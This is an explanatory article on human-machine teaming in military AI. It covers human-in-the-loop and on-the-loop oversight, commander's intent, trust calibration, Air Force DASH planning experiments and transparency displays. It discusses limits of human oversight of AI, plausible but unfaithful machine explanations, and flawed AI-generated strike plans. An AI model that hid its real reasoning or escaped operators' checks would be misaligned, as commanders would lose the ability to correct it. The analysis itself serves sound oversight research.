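# Human-machine teaming in military AI: designing for mutual understanding, commander's intent and calibrated trust

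## What a human-machine team is in war, and what its designers are asked to achieve

A human-machine team consists of people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other to carry out a shared task. Military examples include picking out vehicles in hours of drone video, choosing which aircraft should attack a target, planning the movement of fuel, and flying a mission in which one pilot directs several uncrewed aircraft. Soldiers and pilots have worked with automatic equipment for generations, but the word "team" implies a closer dependence, in which a person's decisions change what the machine does and its output then affects what the person decides next.

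Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a policy guide from the Royal United Services Institute and the Special Competitive Studies Project, base their definition on this feedback loop and contrast it with artillery. A gunner knows what the gun can do and, accidents and miscalculations aside, can predict the result of firing it. The gun never produces a finding for the gunner to act on. A drone that classifies targets on its own can report one that nobody had pointed out, while flying under rules set by its operator, who then changes the plan in response. Kaushal and colleagues exclude fully autonomous systems, in which humans have no part in decisions beyond design and launch, because the human and machine no longer depend on each other. They do expect teams to include autonomous components and to serve as a stage on the way to more autonomy, so a system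 that starts as part of a team may later become fully autonomous.

Other sources use the term more loosely. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, list ten related terms, from "human-machine interaction" to "human-autonomy teaming", and distinguish them mainly by how closely the parties collaborate and how much the machine does on its own. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) gives a more practical list of four elements: the humans, the machines, their interactions, and the interfaces, meaning the displays and controls through which they interact. Interfaces matter because a display is often all that an operator sees of the machine. Researchers also dispute whether "teammate" is the right word for a machine at all.

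### Machines that advise and machines that act

A decision support system is software that analyses information and recommends something a person may accept or reject. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is the best-known example. On a smaller scale, seven teams of developers in a July 2025 Air Force experiment built software to recommend the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre, then worked with the recommendations.

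Other machines act themselves, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside a crewed fighter. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the service's fighter acquisition, compared them with earlier drones in an Air & Space Forces Association panel published as *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026). An operator flies a Predator by stick and throttle the whole time, while a Global Hawk follows a route of set points. A pilot leading four of the new aircraft calls plays, as a quarterback or coach would, and software carries out the tactics. Helfrich divides that software into "flight autonomy", which keeps the aircraft safe in the air and seldom changes, and "mission autonomy", which handles the tactics and which he wants to be able to update overnight or between sorties. If he succeeds, the aircraft a pilot flies with may behave differently from one day to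 the next.

Bad advice from a machine does harm only when someone accepts it, so designers focus on the moment when a person decides whether to accept it. A bad action by a machine may take effect before anyone notices, so people influence it mostly beforehand, through the task they give the machine and the limits they set. Kaushal and colleagues call cognitive work with a machine "collaboration" and physical work with one "teaming". The Atlantic Council urges the Pentagon to count both as teaming, and the Air Force does so in its experiments.

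### In the loop and on the loop

With a human "in the loop", the machine cannot continue past a set point until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", the machine continues by itself while a person watches and can step in. Helfrich described the human decision to use lethal force as a red line for the new aircraft, which puts a human in the loop for that decision. The same pilot may be on the loop for everything else the aircraft do.

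Requiring a human's final approval settles on paper who is responsible, but it does not make the team work. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study of what the US Air Force would need to know before bringing AI into command and control, concludes from decades of research that people often struggle to oversee automation. This is partly because people monitor poorly over long stretches and trust automation too much or too little. The equipment can also contribute, since it may not show how it reaches its results, may leave the operator with too little to do, or may present information in a way that biases the decision.

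In the July 2025 experiment, two of the vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. That is about 300 options per problem, or 100 a minute. Nobody can examine options at that rate, so software has to pick the few that reach the operator, and its ranking shapes the decision before the operator approves anything. Approval works as a check only if the operator has the time and knowledge to recognise a bad option. Moving the operator from in the loop to on the loop makes the problem harder. The National Academies expect that keeping people aware of events in high-speed, on-the-loop operations will require new breakthroughs.

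An essay in the defence journal War on the Rocks goes further and warns that if lawyers and compliance officers define trust for the Pentagon, it will spend money on assurances that someone can be blamed rather than on winning wars. This undervalues accountability, which armies need for legal and disciplinary reasons. But the essay is right that making someone accountable for a decision doesn't make the decision sound, and a buyer who specifies only accountability may get a system that doesn't help people make sound decisions.

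### Commander's intent

Armies faced a version of this problem long before AI, because a commander cannot approve every choice subordinates make in battle. The usual answer is mission command, in which the commander gives subordinates the intent and lets them decide how to achieve it. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation. Mission command grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian practice, and the American and British armies have since made it doctrine.

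Suppose a lieutenant is ordered to "seize the bridge by 0600, so that the brigade can cross the river before the enemy's reserves arrive." The first half of the order is the task and the second is the purpose. If she finds the bridge in ruins, she can't complete the task, but she can still serve the purpose by looking for a ford. The purpose also rules out shelling the bridge until it can no longer bear a truck, even if that would let her take it on time. Software that scores plans by whether the platoon holds the bridge at 0600 would rate that plan a success, unless its instructions also required that the brigade be able to cross.

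Military users now expect machines to work from the commander's purpose. Kimberly Crider, the retired Air Force general who chaired the AFA panel, distinguished autonomy, which is carrying out tasks without continuous human control, from "agentic" AI, which also interprets intent, generates options and coordinates actions. In September 2025 the Air Force tested software that wrote courses of action, which are candidate plans for carrying out a mission. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the goal as plans that align with the commander's intent. She reports speed and the share of plans that were viable and tactically valid, but no separate figure for alignment with intent, even though a viable plan can serve the wrong purpose.

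### Trust, reliance and two ways of getting them wrong

Trust is a person's attitude towards depending on a system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as hard to measure and as a product of reason, emotion, personality, past experience and the situation. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of a system that justify depending on it. Reliance is what a person does with the machine's advice, and it can differ from the trust they express, as when an operator claims to doubt the system but accepts every recommendation.

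Automation bias means following wrong machine advice despite having reason to doubt it, while algorithm aversion means rejecting correct advice because it comes from a machine. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, told the AFA panel a story about navigation apps that fits both. Drivers at first overrule the app because they know the roads, but they don't know about the wreck ahead. After ten or fifteen bad outcomes, they start following it. The story does explain how people come to trust a machine, as Cropsey intended, but a driver who has stopped checking the app will also follow it when its map is out of date.

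Trust calibration is the remedy for both errors. It means matching trust and reliance to how well the system performs in the case at hand, which may differ from how well it performed in testing. In the September 2025 experiment, 97% of the best software's plans were viable, but the simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers entered airfield closures and delays by hand. An operator who learned to rely on the tool there would have much less reason to rely on it in a storm than on a clear day.

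### From automation research to the experiments of 2025 and 2026

These ideas come from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. The field studied automation long before the armed forces used machine learning. Its research is useful here but has limits. CSET notes that most research on trust in machines concerns conventional automation and older expert systems, with much less on AI. Chen and colleagues report that most of the 76 human-autonomy teaming studies in an earlier review took place in laboratories and had limited bearing on real operations.

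The National Academies turned this work into a programme for the Air Force. They asked for AI that supports teamwork as well as the task, and sorted their research objectives into near-term (one to five years), mid-term (six to ten) and far-term (eleven to fifteen). They called the full set a prerequisite for safely introducing AI into critical situations. Even the near-term period, counted from 2022, runs to 2027.

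The Air Force experiments already mentioned belong to a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), two-week events in Las Vegas where developers build tools alongside the operators who will use them. In the July 2025 round, software answered in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. In September, when the planning problems were harder, the machines took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes and only 48% of their plans were viable. These figures come from the Air Force, which runs the trials. The 97% figure is for the best of the machine entries and the 48% is for typical human work, so the gap between an average tool and an average crew is probably smaller.

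Later rounds made the task more like war. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes a 2026 event that joined tools from several vendors into one system and had operators evaluate its logic. One captain said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking and could now finish five or six in that time, or about one every ten minutes. After another two-week DASH round, covered in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the programme's director described a move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. For such problems, the share of viable plans is no longer a sufficient measure, because two viable plans may trade lives, time and fuel differently.

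### Five requirements

People tend to do better at work that depends on context, and machines at work that requires volume, speed, precision or repetition. Kaushal and colleagues conclude that militaries should delegate as much as possible to machines and assign people to work at the limits of what the machines can do. The National Academies are more cautious because the division of work also affects workload, awareness and whether people keep their skills. For example, an operator who no longer makes plans may lose the ability to judge them.

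**Mutual understanding.** The operator needs to predict what the machine will do, and the machine needs an accurate record of the operator's goals and current task. Researchers call common knowledge of the task, the equipment and each other a shared mental model. Shannon Pallone, who buys command systems for the Space Force, told the AFA panel of a case where this was missing. Her office had to remove automation from a system because battle managers could not see why it gave its answers and so could not defend them to their superiors.

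**Shared intent.** The machine's recommendations and actions should serve the commander's purpose, even after that purpose changes. The National Academies suggest two-way communication, so that people can give the machine their goals as well as receive its results.

**Calibrated trust** means that operators should rely on the machine when it is trustworthy and step in when it is not. Engineers can help by making systems more reliable and easier to explain, but CSET judges these measures necessary but not sufficient, because people differ and conditions change.

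The National Academies want systems tested throughout their lives, with attention to blind spots and rare cases, because software drifts, enemies adapt and updates alter behaviour. In its 2026 AI strategy, the Department of the Air Force also promises continuous testing. It asks for "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision, not an exhaustive checklist", and changes the role of its AI governance board from managing risk to removing barriers. Rapid fielding is compatible with lifelong testing as long as someone can still withdraw a system when later results are bad.

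### The Air Force's argument over trust

In 2026 the question of trust moved from research reports into public argument. In May, Vice President JD Vance told graduating Air Force cadets not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*, 2026). In July, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said nearly the opposite, in words that Stassis used as a headline, *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026). But that same week Kendall also said that operators have to build a basis for trusting uncrewed aircraft over time, through simulation and exercises (Stassis, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, 2026).

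In September, Michael Hiatt told the Air and Space Cyber Conference that when drones arrive in mass, an airman has seconds to choose between a directed-energy weapon and scarce interceptor missiles, and will press the button only if he or she already trusts the system (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). Hiatt expects people to begin in the loop and later to start the process and stand outside it. He has a commercial interest as chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes directed-energy weapons against drones, but the time pressure he describes is real. Six days later, Tucker (2026) wrote in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. A RUSI paper on trust in military AI also identifies the organisation as the hardest part of the problem.

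More trust helps only where the machine's performance justifies it, though much of this debate treats trust as something the Air Force needs more of. The proposals differ in how an airman should judge that performance. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Cropsey proposes keeping early uses narrow enough that operators know roughly what a good answer looks like and can second-guess the machine. That suits a planning cell with minutes to spare, but it gives little help to Hiatt's airman, who has no time to second-guess anything and must rely on a sense of the system's limits gained in training. The National Academies accordingly ask for practice scenarios that include disturbances, rare cases and novel events, so that crews see the machine fail before they depend on it.

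## Deciding which thinking goes to the machine and which stays with people

The first design decision is which parts of the thinking the machine will do. "Planning" and "targeting" are too broad to hand over whole, because each contains some work that software does well and some that it does badly. A mission is easier to divide between people and machines when it is broken into smaller jobs: noticing something, sorting it with related information, explaining it, predicting what comes next, proposing a response, judging the risks and deciding. For each job, the designer needs to know who can do it, who can check the result and what happens if the result is wrong.

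*Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph (Pfaff, 2026), gives an example of the early jobs. Sensors pick up a group of armoured vehicles in a contested valley. The vehicles are too far apart for a defensive position and too irregularly spaced for an attack, so a pattern-recognition model flags them as unusual. Soldiers in the operations centre suspect a feint, or a screen for something valuable such as air defences. They look for radio signals and supply traffic that would fit either explanation, while the model searches past reports for a precedent. The table below continues the example to the point where a commander has to act.

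| Job | Who can do it | Who can check it | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the odd spacing | Software, across more imagery than a crew could watch | An analyst, for whatever the software flags | The staff never hears of the vehicles |
| Sorting them with related signals and reports | Mostly software | An analyst, by sampling | A vital report sits unread |
| Explaining the formation | Soldiers and software together | Soldiers, in part, by collecting more evidence | The staff prepares for the wrong threat |
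| Predicting the enemy's next move | Both, with wide uncertainty | Nobody until the enemy moves | Forces wait in the wrong place |
| Proposing responses | Software for quantity, people for unusual ideas | Software for fuel and range, officers for the rest | The plan fails, or nobody lists a better one |
| Judging which risks are worth taking | People | Other officers and legal advisers | The force takes losses for little gain |
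| Deciding | The commander | Superiors, mostly afterwards | Nobody can call back the strike |

When a model does the noticing, people can check what it flags more easily than what it misses. An analyst can open a flagged image and see whether it shows a tank, but nobody opens the images the model passed over unless someone has assigned analysts to do so. Suppose a model discards 10,000 images a day, and one in 500 shows a vehicle it should have flagged, for a total of 20 missed vehicles a day. An analyst who opens 100 discarded images at random each day will find about one missed vehicle every five days. A team can use these samples to estimate the model's miss rate.

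### How AI changes the work of a staff

Pfaff argues that AI redistributes thinking across a staff as well as speeding it up. In the older process, separate staff sections went through sensor data, radio signals and supply movements by hand, then compared their findings in briefings. He admits that this description is a deliberate straw man, since many headquarters have already moved on from that process. It was slow, but officers had handled much of the evidence before they had to interpret it. With AI, software does most of the sorting and matching before the evidence reaches them. Officers spend less time assembling the picture and more time working out what it means and how much risk to accept.

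The argument rests on research into distributed cognition, which treats thinking as something that people do together with their tools and each other. Edwin Hutchins, whose study of ship navigation Pfaff uses, found that a crew's knowledge of the ship's position depends on charts and instruments as well as on what any sailor knows. Changing the tool also changes what the person has to do. For example, most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads but can do it on paper, because the paper holds the intermediate steps.

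When a machine assembles the evidence for a military staff, officers are less likely to notice what is missing from it. This also creates confusion about responsibility, which Pfaff leaves unresolved. Armies hold commanders responsible for what they should have known. If that rule stays, commanders may avoid systems they cannot fully understand. If armies relax it to cover only what a commander could have known, commanders can use opaque software as an excuse for human failure.

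Pfaff watched the change over four years of AI targeting experiments at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where a small team came to do work that had once needed far more people. This is useful first-hand evidence, but we would also expect a smaller staff if the software had simply sped up the work. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require a record of who did each job before and after the software arrived.

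### Puzzles and mysteries

Pfaff lists prediction among the jobs for machines, but he separates puzzles from mysteries, a distinction he borrows from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle or predicting how much fuel a convoy will burn, has a right answer, and more data or computing power can often bring the staff closer to it. A mystery, such as whether an enemy commander intends to retreat, has no answer that the staff can confirm in time. More data may not help, because the enemy commander may be bluffing or may not have decided yet. Software can help with mysteries by suggesting possibilities and pointing out contradictions, but Pfaff leaves the judgement to commanders.

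The distinction affects what counts as a reason to trust the machine. When a model labels vehicles, testers can compare the labels with the truth, count the mistakes and retrain it. In the commentary *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that past accuracy is much less help with plans, because a plan may fail despite being the best one available, or succeed for reasons unrelated to the thinking behind it. In the monograph, his example is Ulysses Grant, who left his supply lines behind in the Vicksburg campaign, against the accepted principles of the time. Grant took Vicksburg, but he had no independent way to assess the plan's chances beforehand, and Pfaff allows that it may have been a gamble.

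This seems right about single plans but too pessimistic about predictions. Suppose that on 100 occasions a model gives a 70% chance of an enemy withdrawal, and the enemy withdraws on about 70 of them. The staff has good reason to take the model's percentages seriously, although it can't tell which of the next predictions will come true. In war, it is hard to collect 100 comparable occasions before the enemy changes its habits.

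Most plans contain both puzzles and mysteries. Whether a bomber has enough fuel to reach a bridge is a puzzle, and whether losing the bridge will make the enemy retreat is a mystery. A designer who separates them can have software check the fuel for every plan and save the officers' time for judging how the enemy will respond.

### Pfaff's three tests of fit

For mysteries, Pfaff proposes asking how well the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures suits its situation. He calls this "fit" and divides it into three parts.

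Representational fit concerns the picture the staff works from, which should make the important details easy to find and show how uncertain they are. Pfaff also considers the burden of producing that picture, because a headquarters that sends and receives a lot of data is easier for the enemy to find. To measure how well a model spots unusual events, he suggests the standard F1 score. Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are real, recall is the share of real events that set off an alarm, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If 50 unusual formations appear and the model raises 60 alarms, 40 of them correct, precision is 67%, recall is 80% and F1 is 0.73. F1 gives false alarms and misses equal weight, so a headquarters that could lose a battalion to one missed formation would want to weight misses more heavily.

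Inferential fit concerns explanations, and a good explanation accounts for the evidence, is consistent with what the staff already knows, is updated as the situation changes and gives the commander enough to act on. Officers would list the competing explanations, including the possibility that nothing unusual is happening, and score each against the evidence. In the valley, the explanation that the vehicles are guarding air defences would score lower if nobody could find a radar signal.

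Adaptive fit covers whether a decision turned out well and, if it didn't, whether the staff and the software revised their picture of the situation. Staffs would score all the measures again in each cycle and watch the trend. A steady fall in the scores would suggest that the system no longer suited the fight.

Pfaff also wants "cognitive resonance" between the commander and the machine. He takes the term from *Evaluation and Adaptive Complexity of Cognitive Information Systems* (Putnoki and Orosz, 2025), a short review of software for business managers. Putnoki and Orosz define it as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations, on a scale from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (perfect alignment). They give no formula for calculating it and report no experiment, and they call for more research on measuring it.

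The definition also combines a match with the commander's preferences and a match with her expectations, which she should want to keep apart. Matching her preferences is good if it means the machine recommends plans that serve her purpose, but matching her expectations is dangerous if she expects the wrong thing. If she is convinced the attack will come from the north, a system could score close to 1 by agreeing with her, when she most needs to hear about vehicles in the south. Pfaff himself warns that judging a machine by its agreement with human experience can reinforce bias.

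Pfaff offers these measures as examples of possible metrics and reports no trial of any of them. He sets no passing scores, and many of the measures depend on officers' opinions, so two officers might rate the same system differently. There is also no evidence yet that staffs with better fit make better decisions, and the claim is partly circular because Pfaff counts good decisions as evidence of good fit. A fair test would have outsiders score several staffs before an exercise, using the measures other than decision quality, then check whether the scores predicted which staffs did well. Until someone runs such a test, the framework is a useful list of questions for designers, but a buyer could not use it as a pass mark in a contract.

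### What the DASH experiments measured

In its DASH experiments, the Air Force has measured proposing, one of the seven jobs. Software matched weapons to targets in DASH 2 (July 2025) and wrote longer plans in DASH 3 (September 2025).

In DASH 2, developers first watched crews work without machine help and then built tools for them. The software produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, according to the U.S. Department of War. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the experiment, told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) calculates that this is about three times as many plans at 400 times the rate. The Department's figure and Claude's presumably count different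 things, but neither account explains how they differ.

Officially, the software was about as accurate as people, but Claude said that its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloud. Such a plan can look sound on a screen because the aircraft is in range and the weapon is powerful enough for the target. To catch the mistake, an officer has to know how the sensor behaves in cloud and think to check the weather. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks. He expects later versions to do better, but for the foreseeable future he wants a person to confirm that plans are viable.

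The DASH 3 results look much stronger, with 97% of the best tool's plans viable against 48% of people's. Both percentages need some unpacking.

"Best" means the top performer among tools from seven teams, and Henley gives no figure for the other six. The top score in a group tends to overstate how good that tool is. Suppose all seven tools were equally good, with 90% of their plans viable, and judges scored 33 plans from each. The most likely top score would be 32 out of 33, or 97%, by luck alone. The winning company also did a lot of work by hand. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the company had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts of the briefing for its software. A unit in the field would need someone to do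 that again whenever the data changed.

The human score was low partly by design. The organisers gave people roughly 20 pages to read beforehand, put them under time pressure and set them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The experiment also used unclassified approximations of the data crews normally use. An experienced crew doing familiar work would presumably beat 48%. But war is also stressful and unfamiliar, and software that retains the whole briefing has an advantage in those conditions.

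"Viable" is a lower standard than "good" or "finished". Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the machine's output as "about 80% solutions", which gave her a useful starting point but left her to find and supply the remaining 20%. DASH 3 also provides little evidence of whether developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described, because the simulation did not fully represent weather. Both percentages describe people or machines working separately, so a buyer would also want to know what share of plans was viable after a crew had used the tool, corrected its output and approved the result.

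Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out. If software did all 13, got each one right 97% of the time and nobody caught its mistakes, only 67% of plans would be free of errors (0.97 to the power of 13, assuming that the errors are independent). This matters more as the Air Force connects its tools. DefenseScoop covered a May 2026 round that combined several of them. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported that the Air Force saw faster decisions in that round, and in September *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) described another round.

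### How many plans a staff can check

Claude wants people to check the machine's plans, so checking time matters as much as the machine's planning time. A rough calculation from his DASH 2 figures gives 320 seconds per plan for a crew working by hand (three plans in 16 minutes) and 0.8 seconds for the machine (ten plans in eight seconds), or 4,500 plans an hour if it keeps going. The DASH accounts give no time for checking a plan, so the table uses three assumed times: a glance, a quarter of the time it takes to write a plan by hand, and the full time.

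| Time to check one plan | Plans one crew can check in an hour | Crews needed to check all 4,500 | Speed-up over planning by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | 25 | 15 times |
| 80 seconds | 45 | 100 | 4 times |
| 320 seconds | 11 | 400 | None |

The last column is the time to write a plan by hand divided by the time to generate and check one, which is 320 ÷ (0.8 + 80), or about 4. Generating plans instantly would barely change that figure, because checking takes up nearly all the remaining time. The 400-fold gain therefore shrinks to fourfold if a crew checks every plan it counts, and disappears if a proper check takes as long as planning from scratch. The crew could get closer to 15 by glancing at each plan for 20 seconds, but it could then miss a mistake about cloud.

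Improving the software helps more than adding people to check its plans. In DASH 2, according to the U.S. Department of War, a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. At 4,500 plans an hour, that change would remove at least 900 bad plans an hour. A crew checking 45 randomly chosen plans an hour would see about 14 bad ones, and might not recognise them all.

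Much of the checking is itself a puzzle, so software can do it. A simple rule could reject every plan that sends an infrared weapon into heavy cloud. People other than the planning tool's developers should help write such rules, since a team that forgot the weather in the planner may well forget it in the checker. The crew would then see only plans that had passed, and could spend its time judging the plans' assumptions about how the enemy would react.

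Even so, thousands of plans might pass, and software would have to rank them. At 80 seconds each, a crew could check the top three in four minutes, but could not tell whether the fourth was better. Occasionally adding a randomly chosen plan from further down the list would give crews some evidence about what the ranking leaves out.

### Staff work beyond targeting

Some staff work is easier to check than an attack plan. The CSET study *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) looks at two examples: keeping Army artillery supplied with ammunition and planning the daily air campaign. In both, officers spend much of their time collecting scattered facts and copying them between spreadsheets and slides.

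Ammunition resupply is the simpler case. Faster targeting makes guns run out of ammunition sooner. Artillery units now report their stocks and their expected needs for up to 72 hours ahead, in reports known for being incomplete and inaccurate. Staff officers validate the numbers, write an order by hand and then work out trucks and routes. Software could combine the stocks with the list of planned targets and keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send. This is mostly a puzzle with an answer people can check, since someone can count the shells if the draft looks wrong.

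Air campaigns run on a 72-hour cycle in which planners set objectives, choose targets, match weapons to them, assign aircraft and crews, and write the orders. The target list closes 36 hours before the flying starts. Adding a target after that is difficult because moving one aircraft also affects its escorts, its tankers and the target it was going to hit. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would use software to keep a single current target list, because a planner with an old copy might target something that has since moved to the no-strike list. They would also have it schedule aircraft, much as FedEx and UPS schedule deliveries, and fill in details such as call signs and radio frequencies.

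They doubt that software can reliably match weapons to targets and plan the tactics of each mission, and want experienced people to keep that work. DASH 2 gave software a very similar job, and Claude's example of the infrared weapon supports their caution. The DASH developers might reply that they had only two weeks, and that a missing weather rule is easy to add. The disagreement is about how many such rules there are, and whether anyone can list them before the enemy finds the gaps.

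Checking limits speed in these proposals too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to assign the aircraft in minutes, but they think the step might take a few hours with review and corrections, instead of 12 to 18. If "a few" means three, that would make the step four to six times faster and save at most 9 to 15 of the 72 hours.

These are estimates for systems that do not yet exist, based on the Army's experience with Maven and on commercial delivery firms such as UPS, which, the study acknowledges, do not deliver in contested territory. The study predicts that the software will be easier to get than the data. In one example, a target needs four missiles of a type that only qualified aircrew may use. The software finds two F-35s that can carry two missiles each, and two available pilots. But if the pilots' qualifications are in the squadron's own files, someone still has to call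 the squadron to check them.

A commander could use the time saved to respond faster or to compare more plans and review them properly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that leaders who see the software work quickly will cut the people and hours available for hard judgements, and that officers will stop cross-checking because they assume the system has already done it. Pfaff notes that people also tend to watch a reliable machine less closely. The system's specification should therefore state how many people will review its output and how long they will have, and treat any cut to either as a design change.

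## Helping operator and machine understand each other

Giving officers more time to review a plan helps only if they can tell how the software produced it. The software also depends on the officers, because it cannot plan around a change that nobody has entered and no sensor has detected.

Suppose two soldiers lie wounded at an outpost, and software recommends an ambulance route to a field hospital. The medic in charge needs to know the software's goal, since the fastest road may not be the safest. She also needs to know its evidence, its confidence and its limits, such as whether it accounts for mud, and what it will do next if the road is closed. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) describe a similar case, in which a soldier driving in a partly unmanned convoy needs to know what the system will do when it meets an obstacle. They suggest that the driver should be able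 to ask "what if" questions and get answers in familiar terms. Engineers would have to plan for this from the start.

The software also needs to know the medic's task, workload and priorities, and to receive her corrections. For example, she may be busy with one casualty while the other can wait, and an engineer may have just told her that a bridge has reopened. Sensors might detect some of this, but the National Academies consider it an open question whether tracking the operator's state improves a machine's performance. Software that holds back messages when it detects that she is busy could also hold back a warning about a mined road, so the specification should list the messages that it must always deliver.

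### Shared mental models and shared situation awareness

A mental model is a person's lasting knowledge of how something works. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) divides a team's shared mental model into knowledge of the task, the equipment, the team members' skills, and how they interact, including who does what and when to step in.

Situation awareness is knowledge of what is happening now. The engineer Mica Endsley's standard definition has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. The medic will doubt the route only if she knows both that the software ignores mud, which is part of her mental model, and that it rained this morning, which is situation awareness.

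The National Academies distinguish team situation awareness, in which each member knows what their own job requires, from shared situation awareness, in which members have the same understanding of what they all need to know. For example, a medic and a driver both need to know the route, but only the driver needs to watch the oil pressure.

Researchers usually measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation and asking questions, a method called SAGAT. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), 66 people supervised ground robots and, at five points in a trial, answered one question per robot at each of Endsley's three levels. The maximum score was 30, which implies two robots. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) used a lighter version, with two spoken questions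 at each of four pauses.

To measure shared awareness, testers could ask the crew a set of questions, answer the same questions from the software's stored data, and compare the answers one by one. Total scores can mislead, because if the crew and the software each get eight out of ten right, they may share as few as six correct answers or as many as eight. Testers should also count the questions on which both give the same wrong answer, because nobody will question the error if, for example, both list a mined road as clear.

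The National Academies acknowledge that shared mental models are harder to measure objectively. With human teams, researchers often ask each member to rate how closely pairs of concepts are related, then compare the ratings. There is no obvious way to do this with software. A practical substitute is to show the operator 20 new cases and ask what the software will recommend in each. Some should be cases where the software fails, because an operator who can predict only the routine ones has not learned the software's limits.

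### Three levels of transparency

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues published a model that adapts Endsley's levels into a guide for what a machine should display. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews the experiments that followed. Level 1 shows what the system is doing, level 2 shows why, and level 3 shows what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is. A display can include any level without the others. For the ambulance, the screen might read as follows.

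| Level | What the medic sees |
|---|---|
| 1. What it is doing | Ambulance 2 will take two casualties to the field hospital by the eastern road. Goal: arrive within 60 minutes of pick-up. |
| 2. Why | The river road is shorter (30 minutes), but a drone image taken at 13:10 shows a truck blocking the bridge. |
| 3. What it expects | Drive time about 47 minutes, with an 85% chance of arriving within 60. No images of the last 6 km since yesterday. If the road is closed, the ambulance will stop and ask for instructions. |

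With level 1 alone, the medic can only accept or reject the route. Level 2 shows her that the choice depends on the truck, and the engineer may have told her that someone towed it away at 13:30. Level 3 helps her decide what to do about that. If she is 75% sure that the bridge is open, and finding it blocked would stretch the trip to 75 minutes, the river road would take about 41 minutes on average (0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 75), compared with 47 for the eastern road. But it would have only a 75% chance of meeting the 60-minute goal, compared with 85% for the eastern road. The better route therefore depends on whether the commander cares more about the average time or the chance of arriving within 60 minutes, and representing the commander's real priorities in software is a separate problem.

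The experiments mostly support showing all three levels. In one, people watched for threats in a virtual environment while monitoring a robot that carried a squad's supplies. When the display showed all three levels, they understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better than when it showed only the first two, and they reported no extra workload. The gain was modest, and the display accounted for about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores. Adding symbols for uncertainty did not help further.

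In another study, college students accepted or rejected an agent's plans for a group of uncrewed vehicles. They made the best choices and were best at telling good advice from bad when they saw all three levels. A repeat of the study tested uncertainty information separately and found that it helped, although people took longer to decide.

The third set of experiments suggests that showing operators more information doesn't always help. Participants guided a robotic convoy while software suggested changes of route. Some saw only the suggestion, some also saw a reason ("Dense fog ahead"), and some saw the reason with the age of the information ("Dense fog ahead, 1 hour"). In the first experiment, adding only the reason made people less likely to accept bad suggestions. Adding the age as well removed this benefit, perhaps because "1 hour" could mean an hour old or an hour away. The groups that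 performed worse also reported more trust in the software. A clock time, as in the drone image "taken at 13:10", avoids the ambiguity of "1 hour", but a designer would still need to test it on operators.

### Where explanations come from

The researchers in these studies controlled what the software displayed, so they could make sure that the stated reason was the real one, but a buyer cannot assume this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of explanations. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output and plausible if it makes sense to a reader, so it can be plausible without being faithful. It is useful if it helps the reader achieve a goal, such as deciding whether to rely on the answer.

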